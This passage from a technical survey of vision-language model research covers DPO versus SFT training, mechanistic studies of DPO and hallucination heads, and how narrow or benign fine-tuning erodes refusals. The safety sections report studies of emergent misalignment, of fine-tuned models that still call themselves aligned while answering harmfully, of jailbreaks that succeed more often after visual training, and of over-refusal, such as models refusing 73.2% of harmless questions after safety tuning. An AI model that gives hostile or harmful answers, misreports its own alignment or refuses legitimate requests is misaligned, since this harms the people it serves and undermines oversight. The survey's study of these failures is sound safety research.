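Filtering almost eliminated DPO's lead over SFT on text and charts. More than two-thirds of that lead had come from one benchmark, ChartQA, where SFT scored 58.5% and DPO 67.6%. With the first filter, the scores were 64.6% and 64.9%. Long worked answers probably taught the SFT model a style that suits short chart questions badly, which has little to do with how well it sees. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the SFT model's average fell from 62.2% to 53.2% when answers that were long or contained special markers made up 80% of the training data, while the DPO model's average stayed stable.

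DPO's lead on all four vision-centric benchmarks, with both filtered datasets, is better evidence that it affects how a model handles images. But DPO also led on MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge. The DPO version of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 46.8% and the SFT version 34.7%, a larger gap than any in the table. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data overlapped with MMLU's subjects. SFT may also have damaged abilities the model already had. The SFT runs used five times the learning rate of the DPO runs, because the two losses work best at different rates. In addition, nothing in the SFT loss discourages drift from the starting model.

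Song and colleagues acknowledge that the supervision was not quite equal either, because DPO learns from two answers per question and SFT from one. Quantity alone doesn't explain the result. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO trained on 3,000 samples averaged 60.4%, compared with 59.5% for SFT trained on 40,000. But a rejected answer shows the model which details are wrong, which extra preferred answers don't. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of DPO and its rejected answers. Adding a term that makes rejected answers less likely to the SFT loss would help separate the two.

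With the other settings fixed, DPO's average peaked at 61.4% with 60,000 preference samples and fell to 54.7% with 150,000.

### Tests on the detached encoder

To test whether training had changed the image encoder itself, Song and colleagues detached the encoder and its projector from the language model and trained a linear probe to classify ImageNet photographs from their output vectors. For the 400-million-parameter encoder trained with the 3-billion-parameter language model, the probe was 1.83 percentage points more accurate after DPO than after SFT. For a smaller encoder trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 1.96 points more accurate. The size of the language model had a larger effect than the training method. After DPO, the probe was 4.4 points more accurate for an encoder trained with the 7-billion-parameter model than for one trained with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

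They also trained a small two-layer network to label each patch of an image with the kind of object it showed. DPO gave the best results for all six encoders they tried, with a gain of 1.08 points for a large CLIP encoder. They then measured how similarly the encoders and five separate language models represent matching content. The DPO encoders scored higher, as did encoders trained with larger language models. This similarity is the representational alignment that Shu and colleagues describe, but a higher score doesn't mean a dictionary of text features could be used to interpret the encoder's output.

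Probes identified object categories slightly better from the encoder's vectors after DPO than after SFT. Song and colleagues did not test whether the model's behaviour traces to fewer components or whether explanations of its answers are more faithful, so it is unclear whether DPO also made the model easier to explain.

### Why DPO's gradient maps look focused

Song and colleagues suggest that DPO improves the encoder by giving it a more precise training signal. They calculated the gradients of the DPO and SFT losses with respect to the encoder's output and mapped their size at each image patch. For a question about curtains, DPO's gradient was concentrated in the relevant part of the room, while SFT's was scattered.

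The DPO loss would produce this difference even if DPO were no better at teaching a model to see. Write $A$ for the encoder's output and $\Delta$ for the bracketed gap in the DPO loss. Then

$$\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_A\log p_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)-\nabla_A\log p_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)\big].$$

The two answers about the curtains are identical until the preferred one describes a floral pattern and the rejected one calls the curtains white. Every token before that point has the same probability in both answers, so its contribution cancels exactly.

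Suppose the gradients at three patches, showing the window, the sofa and the floor, are $(5,3,3)$ for the preferred answer and $(1,3,3)$ for the rejected one. SFT uses the first set, which covers the whole room. DPO uses the difference, $(4,0,0)$, which is nonzero only at the window. When the model was asked to describe a whole photograph, both maps were diffuse. This account would predict that result, since two long descriptions can differ about any part of the image.

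A simple control would be to calculate the SFT gradient using only the words that differ between the two answers. If that map were equally focused, the choice of words would explain the focus. In either case, the maps show where changing the image vectors would reduce the training loss on one example, but they don't show why the trained model gives a particular answer.

### GRPO and reusable encoders

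Song and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with GRPO and, separately, with SFT. GRPO averaged 65.9% on the benchmarks and SFT 62.8%. GRPO's encoder scored 53.94% on ImageNet, against 52.01% for SFT's, and was 1.83 points better at labelling patches. The comparison does not include the model before either kind of training, so GRPO may have improved the encoder or SFT may have made it worse. There is some evidence that DPO improves the encoder, because ImageNet accuracy rose as Song and colleagues added preference data, while adding SFT data brought no such gain.

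Their proposed method, PIVOT, uses a language model and DPO to improve an encoder, then moves the encoder to a new VLM. The first stage uses about 3 million instruction examples and 20,000 preference pairs, and takes 18 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The encoder then stays frozen while the new VLM's projector and language model train. The table gives the new VLM's average benchmark score with the original encoder, the PIVOT encoder, and an encoder tuned with SFT instead of DPO on the last 20,000 samples.

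| Encoder | Original | Tuned with SFT | Tuned with DPO (PIVOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP1, 400 million weights | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2, 400 million weights | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2, 1 billion weights | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

PIVOT made the smaller SigLIP2 encoder more useful than the original larger one, but so did the version without DPO. SFT alone produced 54% to 69% of the total gain, so most of PIVOT's benefit comes from training the encoder with a language model rather than from DPO specifically. The advantage also shrinks if the new VLM's training updates the encoder. In that setting, PIVOT added only 0.7 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

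### Does the improvement come from the encoder or the language model?

Studies from 2026 mostly trace the benefits of reinforcement learning to the language model. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to play three simple visual games and to find objects in simulated rooms. They then asked it questions about still images from these environments, such as how many holes a frozen lake had. GRPO improved accuracy by up to about 11 points, while SFT on expert moves did not improve it.

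Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the model at 11 points in the GRPO run. Probes on the encoder's output gave the right number of holes 66% to 69% of the time throughout, while the accuracy of probes on a middle layer of the backbone rose from 80.6% to 91.7%. Before GRPO, the model answered only 28.9% of these questions correctly, so its middle layers already contained far more information about the holes than its answers reflected.

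Attention to the image also rose slightly during GRPO, with the average image token going from 0.340 to 0.358 times the attention received by the average token overall. To test whether extra attention helps, Zhang and colleagues added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of image tokens in the second half of the untuned model's layers. This multiplies each image token's weight by $e^\lambda$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The model then answered 9 more of the 180 frozen-lake questions correctly, and 4 more of the 140 questions about a box-pushing puzzle.

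These gains are small, and the intervention can shift attention much more than GRPO does. When the researchers trained $\lambda$ instead of choosing it, relative attention to the image in the box puzzle rose from 0.411 to 0.632, more than ten times the shift they measured during GRPO. More attention to the image can evidently help, but it is unclear how much of GRPO's benefit came from its much smaller shift.

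*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared three families of models whose developers had applied SFT and then RL. A model earned credit toward its vision score only for questions it answered correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image. RL lowered this score in two families (from 47 to 42 and from 40 to 35) and raised it in the third (from 44 to 50). The score can also fall because a model gets better at guessing without the image, so the two declines don't prove that vision got worse.

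When Li and colleagues copied the middle and late layers of each RL model into its SFT predecessor, scores on text-only mathematics rose by 1 to 4 points in all three families. They argue that RL's gains depend on changes to these layers, but a second experiment supports this claim less than they suggest. RL raised one SFT model's reasoning score from 26 to 34. The score still reached 34 when they froze the late layers during training, and it reached 38 when they froze the middle layers.

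GRPO can improve visual answers without changing the vision encoder. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GRPO to train only LoRA weights in the language backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Copying the tuned layers into the original model, starting from the last, raised accuracy on a set of misleading visual questions from 11.6% to 65.2%. Copying only a middle range of layers raised it to 24.3%.

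None of this directly contradicts Song and colleagues, who compared GRPO with SFT, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared it with the untuned model. Both sets of results would follow if SFT damages the encoder and GRPO leaves it roughly as it was. A researcher could test this more directly with Song and colleagues' matched DPO and SFT models by combining the DPO encoder and projector with the SFT backbone, then doing the reverse, to see which part produces the higher scores. The parts might not fit together perfectly, but they share a starting point.

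The choice of reward may explain some of the disagreement. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two VLMs with about 2 billion weights to transcribe a puzzle from an image before solving it. They measured perception by the accuracy of the transcription, and reasoning by how well the model solved the puzzle when given a correct transcription. On Sudoku, SFT improved Qwen3-VL's perception by 9.8 points and its reasoning by 43.6. The transcription made up 2.5% of the answer's tokens, so it had little influence on the averaged loss. Giving the transcription more weight in the loss raised the share of puzzles solved from 6.4% to 18.4%.

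GRPO also improved reasoning more than perception, but giving the transcription more weight made the results worse. Wu and colleagues traced the imbalance to the reward, which depended only on the final solution. The reward's correlation was 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct transcription. Adding a reward for accurate transcription raised the share of puzzles solved by up to 6.0 percentage points.

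For their GRPO comparison, Song and colleagues used VLM-R1, a system that trains models to draw boxes around objects and so directly rewards them for finding things in an image. Zhang and colleagues mainly rewarded success in a game or search. This difference could be one reason only Song and colleagues found a better encoder after GRPO.

### How DPO changes a language model

The encoder tests can't show what DPO does inside the language backbone, which usually holds most of a VLM's weights. The more detailed evidence comes from text-only models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how DPO makes a model's output less toxic. They attributed the effect mainly to a few "toxic neurons" that became less active. A neuron here is one unit of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose output can be written as

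$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds to the residual stream and $m_i$ is its activation. A neuron counts as toxic if $v_i$ points in a direction associated with toxic text. On this account, the effect of DPO would be localised to a small number of components.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that changes in the activations of toxicity-related neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect. They took four models before DPO, identified the 256 neurons in each that best matched a toxicity probe, and set their activations to the average values after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

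DPO instead made small changes throughout the MLP layers. The vectors $v_i$ hardly moved, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between their values before and after DPO, but small shifts in activation added up. Changes in 52% to 58% of neurons reduced the toxicity signal, while changes in the rest increased it. When Yang and colleagues applied only the reducing changes to Llama-3.1-8B, its toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 after DPO.

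That experiment suggests that searching for a few decisive neurons would miss most of what DPO did. It does not reveal a specialised mechanism, because the researchers selected neurons by whether they reduced the signal and ended up with more than half of all MLP neurons.

DPO can also make some information harder to read from a model's activations. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-training methods to three text models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They trained linear probes on each model's activations to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. DPO made the two kinds of answer harder to separate in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, while GRPO and a method called KTO made them easier to separate. Yet both models scored slightly higher after DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, with Llama going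 from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen3 from 7.35 to 7.39.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the loss of separability to DPO rotating features that the original and tuned models share. This explanation is less certain because they inferred the rotation from crosscoders and did not test it by changing the features. Elluru and colleagues' pruning experiment also shows that shared features can rotate without any learning. Sinha and colleagues trained the methods on different versions of the preference data, so the loss alone may not explain the differences between DPO and GRPO.

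DPO may work differently in a VLM's backbone than in a text model. The two responses in a VLM preference pair often give conflicting descriptions of the image, and when training updates the whole model, some of the changes can occur in the encoder and projector. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in VLM language layers, so their results don't show whether DPO's changes in a VLM are as widely spread as those Yang and colleagues found in text models.

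## What fine-tuning on narrow data does to safety training

A chat model refuses harmful requests because earlier training, often on preference data, taught it to. Later fine-tuning on a narrow task changes the same weights and can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. If the narrow data is itself harmful, the model may also start giving hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and a well-known example is a text model fine-tuned only to write insecure code.

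A drop in refusals can reflect different changes inside the model. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. A VLM may also refuse text-only requests as often as before but refuse less often when an image is present.

### Broad effects from a narrow dataset

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma3-4B, a VLM with 4 billion weights, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions, none of them related to the training topic. Another model rated each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The table shows average scores on the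 questions with images.

| Version of Gemma3-4B | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.37 |
| LoRA rank 8 | 39.12 |
| LoRA rank 128 | 70.71 |
| LoRA rank 256 | 71.38 |
| Trained on 10% harmful and 90% benign data | 39.12 |
| Rank 128, with the best steering setting | 50.36 |
| Rank 128, retrained on benign data | 40.79 |

On text-only questions, the rank-8 model scored 1.19 and the rank-128 model scored 41.19. A text-only safety test would therefore have missed the problem in the rank-8 model.

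The scores for rank 8 and for 10% harmful data are identical, including the margin of error (1.51). This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the claim that a small share of harmful data is enough needs checking.

The scores also mix harmfulness with hallucination. The rating instructions counted misdescribing the image as misalignment, and an answer that described a skydiving scene unrelated to the photograph scored 95. Text-only answers can't be penalized for this, which may explain part of the gap between the two sets of questions. The text-only questions were also less like the training data, since all the training examples contained images. The reported comparison is with the untuned model. A comparison with a model tuned only on benign answers to the same photographs would show how much of the rise came from the harmful content.

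### How few dimensions does the change occupy?

Gulati and Raval recorded the tuned model's activations at the final token position and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors. If $\sigma_i$ is the size of the $i$-th component, the share captured by the first $k$ is

$$\rho(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

In the language model, ten components captured 60% to 70% of the total, regardless of LoRA rank. In the image encoder, fewer than five captured most of the total. Gulati and Raval conclude that the harmful behaviour is confined to a low-dimensional subspace.

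The calculation doesn't establish this, because it describes all of the tuned model's activity on those inputs, not just the part that fine-tuning changed. Suppose two activations are $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,-1,0)$, and fine-tuning adds 1 to the third coordinate of each. One component captures 99% of the total both before and after, but it is almost perpendicular to the change. The untuned Gemma might also have 60% to 70% of its activity in ten components. Decomposing the differences between the two models' activations would be a better test, especially alongside the same calculation for a benign fine-tune. Even then, LoRA would account for some of the result, since a rank-8 update can add at most eight directions to each matrix's output.

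Their steering experiment does use the difference between the models, averaged over a set of prompts to give a vector $c$. They subtracted $\alpha c$ from the tuned model's activations at one layer. With $\alpha=1.1$, the score fell from 70.7 to about 55. The best setting, $\alpha=1.7$ at layer 20, lowered it to 50.4, which undoes about 29% of the rise caused by fine-tuning. Adding half the vector at the same layer raised the score to 79.2, so the direction influences the behaviour.

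Most of the misalignment could survive steering for at least two reasons. An average can hide changes that differ between inputs, as with the concept shift vectors discussed earlier. Steering at layer 20 also leaves the tuned weights in the 14 later layers unchanged. Steering too strongly can make answers incoherent, which is probably why the same strength of 1.7 brought the score back up to 69.1 at layer 25. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent answers from fine-tuned text models that received unreliable safety ratings. Gulati and Raval limited the strength to keep answers coherent, but they don't report what steering did to the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks.

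Retraining on about 2,000 benign examples from an unrelated domain worked better than steering but still left a score of 40.8. Some of that improvement may be superficial. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned language models, and the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. They also found that previously reported internal signs of misalignment did not consistently track the models' behaviour.

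The evidence for a compact cause is better in text models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) used SAEs to compare four models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation strengthened, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity weakened. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. Gemma's average difference vector achieved a much less complete recovery, although the models, data and scoring all differ.

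If refusals depend on a small subspace, protecting it during fine-tuning should help preserve them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) does this in text models by penalising only the part of each update that falls within the subspace. Ten harmful examples were enough to cause widespread safety failures under ordinary LoRA training. The protected models kept refusing, with a modest loss of performance on other tasks. This supports the idea that a few directions matter for refusal, but it doesn't show that emergent misalignment involves the same directions.

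### Does ordinary visual instruction tuning weaken refusals?

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed unsafe text and images from LLaVA's training data, then used the rest to turn LLaMA-2 Chat 7B into a VLM. Visual training raised the success rate of harmful text prompts from 10.4% to 54.4%, although the model's other language abilities barely changed. Since these prompts contained no images, the training must have weakened the language backbone's own refusals.

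The original model also refused 68% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. After visual training it refused 19.6% of them, so it had become less likely to refuse in general.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of harmful requests when they came with an ordinary photograph, 56.9% when they came with a blank image, and 1.9% when they were text alone. The weights were the same in all three conditions, so forgotten training cannot explain the difference.

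These results are compatible. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists both new visual inputs and safety lost during fine-tuning as causes. The studies also used different backbones and prompts, and many of Lee and colleagues' prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to get around refusals. A model can lose its resistance to disguised harmful requests and still refuse plain ones.

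Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that the two causes are separate. During visual training, they froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had identified as important for refusing harmful requests. This reduced the loss of safety more than freezing other layers did, but mainly on text prompts. Safety on prompts with images improved only modestly. The lost text refusals can thus be partly traced to changes in these layers.

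### What an image changes

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) report that images shift a model's internal representation of a request towards "safe". They trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to separate safe from unsafe text requests, with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. When they replaced the image captions in these requests with the actual images, the same probes classified about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. Attacks succeeded more often when this shift was larger.

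D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found the opposite shift in newer models. They asked Qwen3-VL, Gemma3 and InternVL3.5 to caption safe and unsafe images, and compared the activations with a refusal direction derived from text. In Gemma3, where the effect was strongest, the activations for both kinds of image leaned towards refusal. Yet without steering, the model refused only 0.1% of the safe images. A model therefore won't necessarily refuse when its activations are on the refusal side of a boundary drawn for text.

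An image seems to add a large component, mostly unrelated to safety, to a model's activations, and the direction of this component may depend on the model and task. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the component by averaging activations for plain images in random colours, then subtracted it. This made safe and unsafe images easier to separate and steering with the text direction more selective. Qwen3-VL's refusals of unsafe images rose from 14.2% to 78.5%, while refusals of safe ones rose from 0.1% to 2.2%. But on Qwen3.5, the method lowered accuracy on MMMU, a test of knowledge and reasoning about images, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

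Part of the mismatch between images and text arises before visual training changes the language model. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the distance between image and text vectors after projector training. Models with a larger gap at that point gave more unsafe answers after instruction tuning. The correlation was 0.78, but with only about five models, it could easily be due to chance. More convincingly, penalizing the gap during projector training reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.3 percentage points in an experiment that used no safety data.

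A different kind of failure occurs when the danger depends on a detail in the picture, such as a red traffic light when someone asks whether to cross. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differed in only one such detail and showed them to three VLMs with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it still correctly answered a direct question about the detail.

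They traced these failures to the step where information passes from the image positions to the text that follows. Strengthening the text's attention to the most relevant image positions corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, while the best of four other methods corrected 18. They also found a single direction that represented the verdict whether the danger came from a word or from the image. Removing it erased most of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts, but removing the direction for "Yes" versus "No" did not. Because of that control, this is much stronger evidence for a compact representation of safety than the component count for Gemma. These findings do not explain why blank images weaken refusals, since a blank image contains no hazard to miss.

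### What survives when refusals weaken

Text models that lose refusals after fine-tuning still appear to recognise harmful requests, so "forgetting" is a misleading name for the loss. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, then applied the same probes to 138 versions fine-tuned on benign data. In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA training on ordinary instructions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, whereas training on school mathematics problems left it almost unchanged.

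At the last word of the request, the probes still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version. A few tokens later, at the last position before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. Across all 138 models, the remaining separation tended to be smaller in models whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

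The distinction is intact a few tokens earlier, so a researcher who read only the later position might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning was erasing it. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the distinction at that earlier position. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a backbone before and after visual instruction tuning. Doing so would help explain what happened to Lee and colleagues' model, whose activations in layers 6 to 14 changed substantially, with a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.5. That figure alone can't show whether the distinction survived.

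Further training can restore refusals, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues followed visual training with supervised tuning on safety data, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the model refused 73.2% of the harmless questions. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025), VLMs trained with too many refusals rejected more than 99% of harmful text prompts but answered only about half of benign ones. Safety tuning was more selective in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers requests to locate things in an image. It raised refusals of harmful requests by 76 to 90 percentage points and unnecessary refusals by only 2.3 to 3.5. In the model's internal representations, harmful requests moved towards a reference group of harmful text prompts, while benign ones stayed near the harmless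 group.

### Finding a harmful change without knowing what it is

A change along a few directions is easier to describe and steer than one spread across thousands. But in most of these studies, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Gulati and Raval had the original Gemma and knew that the tuned version was misaligned. Someone checking an unfamiliar model may not have the original version or know whether the model is misaligned.

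Cao and colleagues' frozen probes are closer to a practical check because they require the original model and a list of harmful requests, but no knowledge of the fine-tuning data. They would probably miss some emergent misalignment, though, because a model can still refuse to help with a bank robbery while insulting the people in a holiday photograph. It may also be simpler to count how often the fine-tuned model refuses the listed requests than to use the probes.

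Asking a model whether it is aligned is unreliable. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter text model on six kinds of harmful data. Of the versions that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned, but others still identified as aligned. Activations may be more informative. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned a text model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Such predictions could help choose which questions to test, but someone still has to write the questions.

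To show that SAEs or crosscoders can detect misalignment unprompted, researchers would need to test them on a mix of harmful and benign fine-tunes without knowing which were which, and count false alarms as well as successes. False alarms are a concern because harmless training also changes the model. Cao and colleagues trained a second set of probes to distinguish long requests from short ones, a difference unrelated to safety. At the position just before the answer, those probes lost more than a quarter of their separation even in models that refused as often as before. Refusal may also be harder to isolate in some VLMs than in others. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) instructed three models to decline uncertain questions. The activations for declined and answered questions separated clearly in Qwen3-VL, moderately in LLaVA-1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision.

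## Removing and retraining components: where hallucinations come from

Hallucinated words are easier to find than misaligned answers because anyone can check a caption against its photograph. Researchers can switch off parts of a model one at a time and measure how much less likely each wrong word becomes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for every attention head in the language backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They traced much of its object hallucination to a small group of heads whose attention patterns resemble those in the original language model. Retraining only those heads reduced hallucination, but retraining the whole model did not.

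### Scoring every attention head

Yang and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe 1,500 COCO training images in detail and marked each object it mentioned as real or hallucinated. They then set the output of one component $c$ to zero, gave the model its own caption up to each hallucinated word, and recalculated that word's probability. The influence score is the average drop:

$$S_c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[y_t\text{ is hallucinated}]\,\big[P_M(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t})-P_{M\setminus c}(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t})\big],$$

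where $m$ is the number of hallucinated words, $M$ is the intact model and $M\setminus c$ is the model without the component. On average, attention modules had 3.5 times as much influence as multilayer perceptrons, although they hold half as many weights.

The next step was to score the 1,024 individual heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. A high influence score isn't enough to single out a head, because removing one that the model needs for fluent writing makes every word less likely. The researchers therefore subtracted the head's influence on real objects:

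$$S_h^{\text{contrastive}}=S_h^{\text{hallucinated}}-S_h^{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose removing a head lowers the average probability of hallucinated objects from 0.40 to 0.37 and of real objects from 0.70 to 0.68. The two influence scores are 0.03 and 0.02, so the contrastive score is their difference, 0.01. Yang and colleagues plot LLaVA's heads on a scale that goes up to about 0.01, so even the most influential heads have small individual effects.

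The heads with the highest contrastive scores are called hallucination heads. Most are in the middle and later layers, but so are most of the heads with the lowest scores, which favour real objects. The ranking was fairly stable. Replacing a head's output with its average value instead of zero gave a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original scores, and using 500 images instead of 1,000 gave 0.93.

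Testing heads one at a time can still miss some that matter. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one changes little because the other compensates. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, ran into this problem when they asked models to name the main object in a picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases. They instead switched off many different sets of heads and fitted a linear regression,

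$$\hat{\pi}(z)=z^{\top}\theta+b,$$

where $z$ records which heads are on, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted score of the answer, and $\theta$ gives each head's contribution. The regression explained more than 77% of the variation on average in all ten models they tested, which had 1 to 13 billion weights. Applying it to hallucinated words would show whether the list of hallucination heads is complete.

### Attention patterns inherited from the language model

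LLaVA's hallucination heads gave 4.75 times as much attention to text (the question and the caption so far) as to the image, compared with 1.35 times for non-hallucination heads. But a preference for text doesn't by itself make a head harmful. Yang and colleagues found a head in layer 31 that attends mostly to text but has no particular influence on hallucination, and they suggest that such heads keep the writing fluent.

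To find out where the preference came from, the researchers gave Vicuna, LLaVA's original language model, the same questions and captions, with a placeholder for the image. They then compared how the same heads in the two models distributed attention among the words of the caption. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top non-hallucination head. The same comparison between MiniGPT-4 and Llama-2-7B gave 0.93 and 0.59.

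Yang and colleagues also repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning and tracked the attention maps over about 5,000 steps. The maps of the top three hallucination heads changed noticeably more slowly than those of the top three non-hallucination heads. This suggests that instruction tuning teaches the model to use images while leaving some of its old text-based behavior nearly unchanged.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, found much the same in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The 20 heads whose removal most reduced the probability of hallucinated words gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.5 times for the 20 least influential heads. The first group's similarity to Vicuna's heads was 0.81, and the second group's was 0.69. The agreement shows the pattern is reproducible, but both teams used the same model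 and chose heads in a similar way.

There is good evidence that these patterns came from the language model, but it is less clear that inheriting them causes hallucination. A head that attends little to the image may also change little when training introduces images, so its focus on text could explain its similarity to Vicuna. A direct test would be to restore these heads' original Vicuna weights in LLaVA. If slow learning causes hallucination, undoing the little these heads learned should increase it, and doing the same to other text-focused heads should not.

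Useful heads also seem to depend heavily on the language model. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched eleven VLMs for "visual retrieval heads", which find the part of an image that a request refers to. They scored each head by how much attention it gave to the correct region while the model wrote its answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off the 20 highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy at locating objects from 86.2% to 7.5%, while switching off 20 random heads reduced it only to 86.1%.

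These heads occupied similar positions in models that shared a language backbone but had different encoders, projectors and instruction data. For example, Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both use Llama 3. Switching off heads in Magma at the positions found in LLaVA-NeXT reduced Magma's accuracy from 68.8% to 0%, and the reverse test reduced LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%. The backbone therefore seems to determine which heads will retrieve visual information, even though a text-only model has no images to retrieve it from. But the fact that heads are inherited from the backbone doesn't fully explain why some of them promote hallucination.

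### Switching off text attention or retraining the heads

Yang and colleagues developed two remedies. The first works during text generation and doesn't change the model's weights. Before each new token, it adds up each hallucination head's attention to text. If the total exceeds a threshold (0.4 for LLaVA), it sets that head's text attention to zero for that token. Permanently setting these heads' text attention to zero also reduced hallucination, but it harmed the quality of the writing more.

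The second remedy is targeted fine-tuning. For LLaVA, it trains only the 30 highest-scoring heads and the model's output layer, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t})+\lambda\sum_{h\in H}\log A_h^{\text{text}}(t)\right],$$

where $H$ is the set of chosen heads and $A_h^{\text{text}}(t)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to text at step $t$. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second rewards the model for reducing text attention, with $\lambda=2$.

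Halving one head's text attention lowers the loss by $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, as much as raising the probability of a target word from 25% to 100%. Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the loss as much as going from 0.8 to 0.4, so the penalty keeps pushing text attention down, however low it gets. In practice, the first term and the short training run limit how far it falls. Yang and colleagues trained for 200 steps, which took less than 3% of the computation used for LLaVA's instruction tuning.

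In the attention heads, retraining updated only the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. Training the value matrices as well made hallucination worse.

The table shows CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I, in that order, on 500 images from each dataset. The researchers identified the heads on COCO. The Nocaps images come from that dataset's out-of-domain set, which contains objects that COCO does not cover.

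| Model and dataset | Original model | Text attention switched off | Heads fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 51.8 / 13.3 | 29.6 / 8.0 | 35.0 / 8.7 |
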